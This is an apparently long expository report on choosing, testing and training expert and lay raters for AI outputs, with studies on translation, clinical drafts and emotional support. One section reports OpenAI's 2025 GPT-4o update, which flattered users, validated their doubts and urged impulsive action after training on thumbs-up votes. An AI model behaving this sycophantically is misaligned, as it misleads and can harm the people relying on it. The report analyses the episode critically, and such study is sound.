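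To test whether readers notice endorsement and soothing, Chi and colleagues showed each of 94 American adults one post with its three replies. Two experts from a university counselling programme judged 60 of the same replies. Both experts saw endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters also saw it in 18 of those (60%). When both experts saw no endorsement, the lay majority also saw none 86% of the time. Lay raters noticed soothing more often, in 86% of the instances that the experts agreed on.

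The lay raters could tell the replies apart to some extent, correctly guessing the assigned role 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But they rated the replies about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer with only these ratings would not have known that the model took the user's side more often when it played the friend.

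The 60% is based on only thirty instances, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 42% to 75%. The experts also found endorsement hard to recognise, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. Because the test counted only instances that both experts recognised, lay raters may miss an even larger share of the subtler ones. Chi and colleagues also did not measure harm, and agreeing with someone whose employer has treated her unfairly may be the right thing to do.

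When a model has heard only one side of a quarrel and still affirms that side's account, its endorsement resembles a confident wrong answer. Chi and colleagues did not test factual errors, but broken web addresses won over Anthropic's raters, which suggests that factual errors can appeal to raters too. Expertise gives only partial protection, since physicians also missed mistakes in drafted replies to patients.

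In both studies of emotional support, models agreed with the experts more closely than lay raters did. Kumar and colleagues measured a median kappa of 0.60 between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts. On endorsement, the two models Chi and colleagues used as judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average, compared with 0.41 for the lay average. A company that wants an expert verdict on thousands of replies could therefore have experts judge a sample and, if a model agrees with them on it, use the model for the rest. Chi and colleagues warn, however, that a model may share blind spots with the model whose text it judges.

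### Translation

Machine translation researchers faced this problem years before developers began hiring raters for chatbots. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, compares translation systems every year, and in 2020 it relied partly on crowd workers to rate them. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, including some human translations. The professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which has raters highlight each error and label its type and severity. A major error usually lowered the score by 5 points and a minor one by 1 point, but a minor punctuation error lowered it by only 0.1.

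For Chinese into English, WMT's crowd workers ranked a human translation last of the nine they scored, while the professionals ranked both human translations first. The two sets of rankings were negatively correlated across systems. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the crowd workers gave each translation a single score after comparing it with an English reference, without using the Chinese source.

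Freitag and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, in which crowd workers and professionals both saw the source text and used the same 0-to-6 scale. For English into German, the crowd's averages for the ten sets ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Both groups ranked the two ordinary human translations highest. The professionals ranked a third human version, which linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could, above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to check. They also cite earlier research in which crowd workers accepted subtle errors more readily than professionals did. Most automatic metrics matched the professionals' ranking of systems more closely than WMT's human ratings did.

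WMT now uses professional annotators. In the 2025 campaign, they marked errors in the text, using MQM for two language pairs and a simpler method, Error Span Annotation, for the rest (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For the next campaign, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge nearly all the submitted systems and to make the evaluation contrastive, with raters judging competing translations against one another.

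A professional title does not guarantee careful work, though. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) gave English texts and Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign to 13 professional translators. The translators, chosen through editing tests and interviews, worked without time pressure. They spent a median of 6.31 minutes on each segment, roughly a paragraph, and marked an average of 4.66 errors in it, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors for WMT's own raters.

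Popov and colleagues also tried a third group of raters, native Russian speakers with strong English who did not need a degree or experience in translation. Using nearly the same procedure as WMT, they spent 2.46 minutes and marked 3.34 errors. So about two thirds of the increase came without professional translators, probably because these raters were better chosen and took longer. Some of the extra marks may reflect fussiness rather than real errors, but the more careful ratings also distinguished the systems better. On these texts, WMT's scores divided eight sets of translations into two statistically distinct groups, these Russian speakers' scores divided them into six, and the professional translators' scores into seven.

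Models trailed people by more in locating translation errors than in judging empathy. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best automatic raters at WMT in 2025 scored 9 to 13% for locating errors, while human annotators scored 47%. Even the human score is low, which suggests that careful people often disagree about exactly where a translation is wrong.

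### User votes and expert doubts at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to trust its users or its testers about an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added, among other changes, a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

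Before each launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI also talk to the new version. This time, some worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company released the update because users had responded positively.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night the company changed its standing instructions to the model, and on Monday it began restoring the model's previous version. OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

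The episode offers suggestive but unclear evidence about experts and lay raters. OpenAI changed several things at once, and it believes that together they weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The testers were company insiders who knew its guidelines for model behaviour, so they were applying OpenAI's own judgement more than supplying outside expertise. Their unease was vague, but it is the only sign of trouble that OpenAI mentions from its tests before the launch.

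The votes misled OpenAI because they measured whether users liked a reply at the time, which was only part of what OpenAI cared about. A user may enjoy hearing that an impulsive plan is a good one and feel differently a month later, but by then her vote is already in the training data. OpenAI later promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before launches, and let testers' concerns block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

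### When the experts' objections should count

The case for using experts is strongest when an error can do harm even if the reader doesn't notice it. For example, a patient may take the wrong dose because of a mistranslation in a fluent sentence. Lay raters may miss such errors, while experts can often explain what is wrong, which can help developers fix the model.

One argument for using lay raters is that they are often the audience. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider their general readers closer to the book-buying public than their MFA readers are. They also cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times*, in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI text. If ordinary readers enjoy a story more, it is not obvious why the judgement of 28 graduates and students of writing programmes should take priority.

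Agreement among experts may also reflect a common education. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote the literary critic Mark McGurl, who observed that American writing programmes taught "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and later switched to "Find your voice". A panel of MFA writers in 1955 might have agreed just as closely on a different standard. The MFA readers' kappa of 0.41 is evidence that they applied similar standards, but not that anyone outside the profession should adopt them. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the MFA writers and told them they had preferred AI texts, many said they could no longer confidently distinguish good AI writing from human writing.

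Even here, the experts' dislike of a cliché may predict what other readers will come to feel, much as the testers' unease at OpenAI anticipated the public reaction. A general reader may not mind a cliché in one excerpt but may mind it after the fiftieth story with the same one. MFA readers, who read a great deal, may have tired of it sooner. If general readers never tire of it, the dislike is only professional taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed people short, separate excerpts, so their results don't show which explanation is right. A company could test this by giving the same readers a model's stories every week for a few months and seeing whether their ratings fall.

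### A rule for choosing

A company can start by asking whether an output would still be bad if every intended reader liked it. If so, it needs experts; otherwise, it should ask the intended readers.

| What the company wants to know | Who should judge |
|---|---|
| Is the medical, legal or technical content correct and complete? | Domain experts |
| Does a translation preserve the meaning? | Professional translators, or bilingual raters who have passed a demanding test |
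| Does a reply flatter the user or endorse a doubtful account? | Clinically trained raters, with a written definition of the behaviour |
| Did the person feel understood? | People who asked for the support |
| Will general readers enjoy a story? | General readers, preferably over many stories |
| Which habits spoil a model's prose? | Professional writers |

Many outputs need both kinds of rater. For example, if a model writes a leaflet explaining a new blood-pressure drug, pharmacists should judge whether each statement is correct and whether anything important is missing. They are poor judges of clarity because they already know the material. Patients can judge clarity, but they shouldn't be asked whether the leaflet is accurate. Asking patients what they would do if they missed a tablet is also safer than asking whether the leaflet was clear, since a patient can find a text clear and still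 misunderstand it.

The pharmacists should review the leaflet first, so that patients don't spend time on text that is about to change. If someone then simplifies it, the pharmacists should check it again, because a simpler sentence may leave out a necessary exception. The company should also keep the accuracy and clarity scores separate. A leaflet that scores 1 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for clarity has the same average as one with the scores reversed, but the first could injure a patient, while the second needs clearer writing. Requiring a minimum accuracy score, regardless of clarity, prevents this confusion.

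Popov and colleagues had translators rate accuracy and fluency separately. The results suggested that the best systems may have overtaken human translators in accuracy while still trailing them in fluency, a difference that a single score would have hidden. But the same translators gave both ratings, so the study does not show that lay readers could judge fluency in their place, and the crowd's preference for literal translations is a reason for caution. Before assigning accuracy to experts and fluency to lay raters, a company should have both groups rate both qualities on a small sample, and should then read the outputs on which they disagree.

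## Recruiting, testing and training raters

Once a company has decided to have pharmacists check its assistant's advice on medicines, it still has to find out which pharmacists do this well. Besides knowing the right dose, a rater has to notice a wrong dose in a fluent reply, judge the two-hundredth reply by the same standard as the first, and stay alert when most replies are fine.

### Defining the competence and finding candidates

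The designers can start by listing the mistakes they most need raters to catch, then work out what someone must know to catch each one. For a medicines assistant, the list might include a dose ten times too high and advice to wait when the patient needs an ambulance. Any practising pharmacist should catch the dose. Catching the bad advice takes experience with sick people, which a pharmacist in a research laboratory may not have. If the raters are there to represent patients, the designers should check only that they read the replies, because screening them by their opinions would distort the sample.

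Many AI developers find experts through intermediaries such as Mercor. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Applicants talk on camera to an AI interviewer. The company requires a small percentage of applicants to share their screens and show their work, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), apparently a repost of a Wall Street Journal article.

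Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists the people who do such jobs: professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with side jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A company that recruits this way will mostly reach people who need work or have time to spare, so it may have to approach busy specialists through hospitals or professional bodies.

### Credentials and work samples

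A pharmacist's licence doesn't show that she will spot an error in text that looks finished. The physicians who missed critical mistakes in drafted replies to patients were all qualified. In the translation study by Popov and colleagues, raters who were not required to have a translation degree came fairly close to the professionals.

A work sample is a better test than a credential because it measures the job itself. The candidate judges 20 or 30 real outputs, using the project's own instructions and time limits. The evidence that work samples are better is indirect, since neither study compared them with credentials as predictors of good rating. Credentials remain useful because the company will usually have to choose the people who mark the samples by their qualifications and experience. A licence is also a sensible way to decide which candidates to test, but it shouldn't replace the test.

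### Testing without an answer key

Designers can create a partial answer key by planting errors. They take replies that a panel has approved, alter some of them (for example, by changing 20 mg to 200 mg or deleting a warning about alcohol), and mix these with unaltered replies. The unaltered replies help identify candidates who object to everything, since those candidates would also catch every planted error.

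Suppose Anna catches 8 of 10 planted errors and wrongly objects to 1 of 10 sound replies, while Ben catches 9 errors but objects to 6 sound replies. If 50 of every 1,000 real replies contain an error, Anna will catch about 40 of them and raise about 95 false alarms, while Ben will catch about 45 and raise about 570. Ten planted errors are also too few to measure a rater's detection rate precisely, because catching 8 of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

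Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake the designers thought of. A model's own mistakes may be harder to see because the rest of the reply often fits them. The designers should therefore include real errors experts have found in earlier outputs. Candidates who know they are taking a test may also search harder than they would during normal work.

A candidate's reasons can reveal more than her verdict when no single detail makes a reply wrong. She writes two or three sentences for each judgement, and experienced raters who don't know her name grade them. They check whether each reason refers to something in the reply and whether it supports the verdict. But they may also reward good writing or their own professional vocabulary. In the fiction study, most lay readers wrote only about flow and clarity, and a panel of MFA graduates would probably mark down a candidate who did the same.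 A candidate can also have a language model write the reasons.

Another method tests candidates on outputs about which a careful panel was unanimous. Suppose five experts judge each reply independently and each is right 80% of the time. They will all be right on 33% of replies and all be wrong on only 0.03%, so a candidate who contradicts a unanimous panel is probably mistaken. But the test leaves out the other two thirds of the replies, where the experts disagreed and good judgement matters most. If the experts share a bias, the calculation no longer holds, and the company may reject a candidate who noticed the problem.

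Ordinary users of a chatbot are harder to test, because they write their own prompts and nobody can require them to judge a reply twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing them pairs of replies from two models, one of which is known to be stronger. Careful users should prefer the stronger model more often than careless ones:

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ - 1/2)

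Here μ is the rate at which people in general prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.7 and a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, η is 0.5. The method needs a lot of data. If the user picks the stronger model in 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for η runs from about 0.01 to 0.95. The method also gives a low η to attentive users with unusual taste, such as one who reads closely but often prefers the weaker model because she wants short answers.

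### Repeated items and what they reveal

Repeating an item tests whether raters agree with themselves. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't just remember their answers. It considers 15 to 20 repeats per rater the minimum. At 5%, a rater has to judge about 300 outputs to reach 15 repeats. The estimate is still rough at that point, since even a rater who is consistent on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true rate between 58% and 92%.

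Ghafouri and colleagues measured how inconsistent raters were in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked to models and scored their replies. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 American raters scored English prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

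Both figures need careful interpretation. In a robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate was 54.9%. PRISM's participants scored several models' replies to the same opening message, so the larger pool probably includes pairs of different replies, and a rater who gives a good reply 80 and a poor one 40 is not inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure includes 392 judgements of pairs in which the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. Of the 281 judgements of pairs they considered equivalent, 29% had scores more than 15 points apart and 17% had scores more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

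Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person's scores for the same reply from the same model differed by at least 15 points. In 25 of these, they judged that the rater had no real opinion to report. One person scored the same polite answer to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out at the time. One such rater gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, these counts don't show how common either problem is among all ratings.

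They then tested what happens when a project removes inconsistent raters. For this they used a different measure, which compares a rater's scores on prompts about one kind of harm with scores drawn at random from everything that person rated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a topic / average variance of equally many random scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a topic are no more alike than random ones. The researchers split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and labelled the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

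Removing the inconsistent raters alone changed the labels on 17 of PluriHarms's 150 prompts, or about 11%. The paper's headline figure of 18.6% seems to also include the 11 labels changed in its other experiment, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The 13.2-point shift it reports in mean ratings is the gap between the two halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much.

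Filtering out less consistent raters changes the labels but doesn't necessarily improve them, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it improves a reward model. The more consistent raters also gave higher harm scores, so removing the others makes the result stricter. Part of that link may come from how consistency is measured. A rater who gives 100 to every prompt about cruelty to animals has no variance on that topic, while one who gives a mild prompt 30 and a graphic one 90 looks less consistent but may be judging more carefully. If the raters are meant to represent a community, removing people on this basis changes whose opinions count. A safer test is to check whether raters give the same score when they see exactly the same prompt again.

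Designers can't rely on raters' backgrounds in place of testing. Education, age, income and politics barely predicted the inconsistency ratios of 97 raters. But a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can give the same answers to repeated items and still misunderstand what the designers are asking.

### Training without teaching raters to copy

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend one or more practice rounds in which a researcher answers questions and gives feedback. They also advise running a small pilot and examining the disagreements, since some will come from unclear instructions that the designers can fix.

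Good and bad training are hard to tell apart because both raise agreement among raters. Kraus and Kroll retell how UCLA researchers classified television programmes by violence and worked hard to make their raters agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Kraus and Kroll conclude that instructions should leave room for ordinary judgement when people understand a concept but can't define it precisely.

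Worked examples can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers of the medicines assistant score ten replies to show trainees, and all the high-scoring ones happen to be long. Some trainees will learn what makes advice safe, while others will learn that long replies score well. Both groups will agree with the designers more often than before.

To check whether training has improved raters' judgment or only taught them the designers' conventions, a company can compare the trainees with outside experts who never saw the training examples. Both groups judge new replies, unlike those examples, before and after the training. If agreement among the trainees rises from 65% to 85% while their agreement with the outside experts stays at 70%, they have probably learned the designers' conventions. That is fine if the raters' job is to apply company policy. It is a problem if the company hired them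 for their own knowledge, as it might hire pharmacists, because their ratings now repeat what its staff already thought.

Trainees are less likely to copy the designers' answer if they judge each example and write down their reasons before seeing it. They should also be able to challenge the answer, which may be wrong if, for example, three of four pharmacists reject it. Raters who represent a community need to practise using the scale, but they should not see the designers' answers.

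### Pay, time limits and unclear standards

Hourly pay for this work varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. In Dzieza's feature, an unemployed writer found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. The Communications Workers of America surveyed 160 US data workers and conducted 15 interviews for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, and found a median wage of $15.

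These figures come from advertisements and a union's survey, so they don't give an average for the market. Advertised rates also leave out unpaid time. In the union's survey, the median worker was paid for 29 hours a week. Two thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. For someone working the median hours at the median wage of $15 an hour, three unpaid hours a week would reduce hourly pay to about $13.60, and eight would reduce it to about $11.80.

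Time limits probably affect quality more directly than the hourly rate does. More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The survey did not measure errors, but these opinions fit the results of Popov and colleagues, whose raters found far more translation errors when they took longer. Payment per task also encourages rushing. At $5 a reply, skimming each one in five minutes instead of spending ten raises a rater's pay from $30 to $60 an hour.

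Workers also have trouble finding out what counts as good work. Dzieza, quoted in Longreads, writes that decent earnings depend partly on each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". A rater who doesn't know whether the platform rewards speed or accuracy has to guess, and speed is easier to measure.

Insecure work also hurts the company, which loses people it has just trained. The writer in Dzieza's feature joined a Mercor project that paused after two days and then ended without warning. The introductory meeting for her next contract was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed. A reporter who has worked for Meta calls humans "the fuel behind the whole thing" in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*.

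A company can avoid some of these problems by paying for training and waiting time, timing careful raters in a pilot before it sets time limits, and telling raters how it will assess them. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option that raters can use without penalty. Without that option, raters who are tired or confused have to make up an opinion.

### Testing during the work, and raters who use AI

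A good test result at hiring doesn't show how carefully someone will work three months later, so projects should keep testing raters with planted errors and repeated items until the work ends. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes one contractor who said they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst reply. A few planted errors a week would probably expose this.

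They are less likely to expose a rater who asks a chatbot for the answer. In September 2026 Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One admitted doing it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. These accounts show that raters were dismissed, but not what share of raters use AI.

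Raters' undisclosed use of a chatbot matters even if its answers are good. If ten raters all consult the same model, the company pays for ten opinions and gets one. The raters will appear to agree closely, but they will all miss the errors that the model misses.

Research on online surveys gives some idea of how common the practice is. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey in mid-2025 and recorded what people copied and pasted. They suspected AI use in 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic found raters for its 2022 assistant. When they disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as a bare "yes" to an open question.

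In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about their own projects. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed them more often, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed some.

Detection is unreliable, both missing AI use and flagging work done without it. The reviewers who check OpenAI contractors' work are told not to use AI detectors, because "They are not reliable", and to judge the overall pattern instead. They look for repetitive words, characteristic punctuation and very quick work. But speed may be a poor clue. The suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, although that difference could be chance. Two human judges passed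 11 participants who had admitted using AI or been flagged by paste records, and suspected 6 others who had not. Nobody knew for certain who had used AI, so the study can't show which method was right.

Even a fairly accurate reviewer will accuse many honest people. If 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and reviewers catch 80% of them but wrongly suspect 5% of the others, they will accuse 80 raters who use AI and 45 who don't. More than a third of the accusations would be false, which is a good reason to test suspected raters further instead of dismissing them.

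Chatbot use is even harder to detect in comparisons, because a rater can ask a chatbot which reply is better and click on it without pasting anything into the form. A company could plant errors that careful people catch but current models miss, and see which raters repeatedly miss them too. It could then invite those raters to judge a new sample during a supervised call. Nerves may partly explain why a rater does much worse on the call than in her usual work, so the company should compare her with other raters who took the same test.

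## Having people correct outputs, step by step

Raters have to read a draft before they correct it, and reading it can change what they would have written. Researchers call this effect anchoring. Because of it, a company that asks raters to fix a text also needs a procedure for distinguishing their own judgement from the draft's influence.

### How drafts influence their editors

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full text. The researchers asked people to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. People changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 2,835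 of 4,503 cases (63%). In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

Readers who didn't know about the AI formed different impressions of the same writers from the two kinds of paragraph. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. In a follow-up experiment, warning writers about such effects did not reliably lead them to edit more. The distortion was smaller but still present when the model started from a writer's full paragraph.

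Some writers may have thought the model argued their case better than they could, so the 63% does not measure anchoring. People may also edit more carefully at work, since nothing important depended on these paragraphs. Still, an edited draft is poor evidence of what its editor thinks. If a company wants to know how patients would explain their views on assisted dying, it should have them write without a model's draft.

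Professionals also stay close to drafts. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 cases. After an hour's break, the physicians edited a model's drafts for the same cases. On a measure of shared wording from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against the note the same physician had written earlier. Some resemblance is unavoidable when people edit, and it does no harm if the draft is right. However, one draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the error, but the least experienced left it in.

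In 2025, Biro and colleagues ran the simulated exercise with drafted replies to patients. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the primary care physicians sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

Short deadlines probably make this worse. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) gave residents three minutes to improve each summary of a hospital stay, without telling them whether a physician or a model had written it. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions and judged that the physician's had fewer invented or wrong details in 52 of 200 evaluations and the model's had fewer in 19, though most of the differences were slight. The model's drafts may have started with more such details, so the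 result doesn't isolate anchoring, but three minutes of editing did not remove the difference.

Professional translators who correct machine translations, a job called post-editing, are supposed to keep most of the draft. For the dataset *LangMark* (2025), linguists with more than five years' experience corrected translated marketing documents. They used glossaries and made the edits needed for accuracy, style and terminology, but did not rewrite the text. One draft had translated a business "pitch" into German as if it meant tar, which an editor who knows the context can easily fix. However, an editor with these instructions has a reason to leave a correct but clumsy sentence alone. A post-edited translation may therefore keep sentence structures that the same translator would not have chosen when translating from scratch.

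### Judging and marking the draft

The editor should read the source material before the draft. For a discharge summary, she reads the patient's record and notes the diagnosis, the changes in medication and the follow-up appointments. She then opens the draft and decides whether to accept, edit or replace it. Her notes help most with omissions, which are hard to spot because, as the review *For the record* points out, the reader has to recognise what is absent.

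Some evidence supports this order. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence. But judging first gives only partial protection. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions unaided, saw a model's answer with its sources, and then kept or revised their own. The model's answers improved their accuracy but also led to false reliance, even though the physicians had answered first. The writers in the political study had also composed their own paragraphs before they saw the model's. A more certain benefit of judging first is that the company has a record of the editor's first opinion and can see when the draft changed it.

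Next, the editor highlights each faulty passage, or the place where something is missing, and names the fault before changing anything. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) provides a usable list of faults for clinical notes: factual error, omission, excessive length, wrong level of detail, and too much or too little confidence. It keeps changes of format and style separate. It defines an "atomic edit" as the smallest change that serves a single intention, so correcting a dose and shortening the same sentence count as two edits. A later reader can then accept one and reject the other.

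*Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) found that identifying errors before fixing them improved corrections of translations, and that a single round of targeted edits was enough. The editors in that study were language models, so the result is only weak evidence about people. But naming faults is also useful because an editor who can't say what is wrong with a sentence may just be replacing the model's style with her own.

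She should also note where each new fact came from. Jeong and colleagues analysed 30,000 patient encounters from an AI note-taking product and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a physician might add a result she heard by telephone. The addition may be correct and important, but it was not in the model's inputs, which matters if the company later trains a model on the correction.

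### Small edits or a new text

The smallest edit that fixes the problem is usually best. It is quick, leaves correct passages alone, and shows exactly what the editor objected to. If she rewrites a whole letter to fix one wrong dose, it is hard to tell which of her forty changes mattered, and she may introduce a new error.

When a draft answers the wrong question or builds on a mistaken diagnosis, an editor can fix every sentence and still keep the mistaken plan. She should instead close the draft and write from her notes, returning to it only at the end to check for useful details she left out. A company can run a pilot to find how many faults a draft can have before editing takes longer than writing afresh, and use that number as the threshold for starting over.

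Finally, the editor records how confident she is in each edit and in any doubtful passage she left unchanged. The cataract surgeon who disagreed with the advice on hair washing but left it in could have marked it as doubtful.

### A second reader, and sometimes a second editor

A second reader now compares the draft with the correction. The reader has the source material and sees the two texts in random order, labelled only A and B, then says which is more accurate, which is more complete and which they would use. A reader who knew which text was the correction might favour it out of respect for a colleague or because they assumed that editing improves a text.

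Blinding never completely hides who produced a text. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), evaluators guessed whether each document came from a physician, a model, or a physician editing a model's draft. The evaluators correctly identified 60% of the edited discharge summaries, while random guesses among the three would be right about a third of the time. Giving the versions being compared the same layout removes some clues.

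One editor and one blind reader are enough for routine work. Two editors cost more but can find faults that a reader comparing two flawed versions might miss. Suppose Editor A finds 12 faults in a batch of letters and Editor B finds 10, with 8 in common. If they work independently and all faults are equally easy to find, the total is about 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so they probably missed one. If both tend to overlook the same kinds of fault, the true total is higher than this estimate.

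This calculation requires the editors to work separately. If they discuss the draft first, the company gets one shared opinion and can't tell whether the junior editor would have noticed a problem the senior one raised. Discussion is more useful after both have submitted their corrections, since one may point to a test result the other overlooked. They can then revise their corrections, but the company should keep the originals.

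If the reader prefers the draft, or the editors still disagree, the case goes to an adjudicator. The adjudicator sees the source material and the reasons for each disputed edit, but not the editors' names, and rules on each edit separately. An adjudicator who has to accept or reject a whole version will sometimes accept an error along with an improvement.

### Two corrections of one letter

Two sentences can't be averaged the way scores of 3 and 5 can be averaged to 4. Suppose a model drafts this letter to a patient's family doctor: "We treated Mrs Hale for pneumonia. She should take amoxicillin for seven more days. We paused her blood pressure tablet, ramipril, and she can restart it when she feels well."

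The hospital record lists two more days of amoxicillin, ending on 14 May. It also shows that her kidney function fell during her stay and includes an instruction for the family doctor to repeat the blood test in a week. It has no instructions on when to restart ramipril, which can affect the kidneys. Two physicians, Okafor and Lind, correct the letter independently.

| | Draft | Okafor | Lind |
|---|---|---|---|
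| Amoxicillin | Seven more days | Two more days | Until 14 May |
| Kidney blood test | Not mentioned | Please repeat in a week | Not mentioned |
| Ramipril | Restart when she feels well | Please decide after the blood test | Restart after three days of home readings above 140 |

The company could ask a blind reader to select the better letter. Selection is quick and keeps each text coherent, so it suits short replies and writing where style matters. Here the reader might choose Lind's letter for its more exact instructions, without noticing the missing blood test.

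A third editor can merge the two versions. She takes Lind's date, which saves Mrs Hale from counting days, and Okafor's request for a blood test. But she can't just add Lind's rule about ramipril, because Mrs Hale might then restart the tablet before anyone has checked her kidneys. Merging can create contradictions that neither version contained, so someone has to read the whole merged letter.

The record settles the first two points. Lind agrees that ramipril should wait for the blood test result when the adjudicator shows him the request for the test. He still thinks Mrs Hale could then follow her home readings and avoid an appointment, while Okafor wants the family doctor to decide. Both plans are defensible, but the letter can contain only one, so the physician responsible for Mrs Hale's care chooses Okafor's and signs the letter. The company keeps Lind's plan in its data as an acceptable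 alternative, because recording it as a mistake would lead anyone who used the data later to think there had been only one right answer.

Even when nobody disagrees, one named person has to sign off on the final text and be able to hold it back, because each person in the chain may assume that someone else checked the dose.

### Whether correction still improves the output

Earlier research gives reasons for doubt. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did not outperform the better of the two alone. In a 2024 trial summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without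 it.

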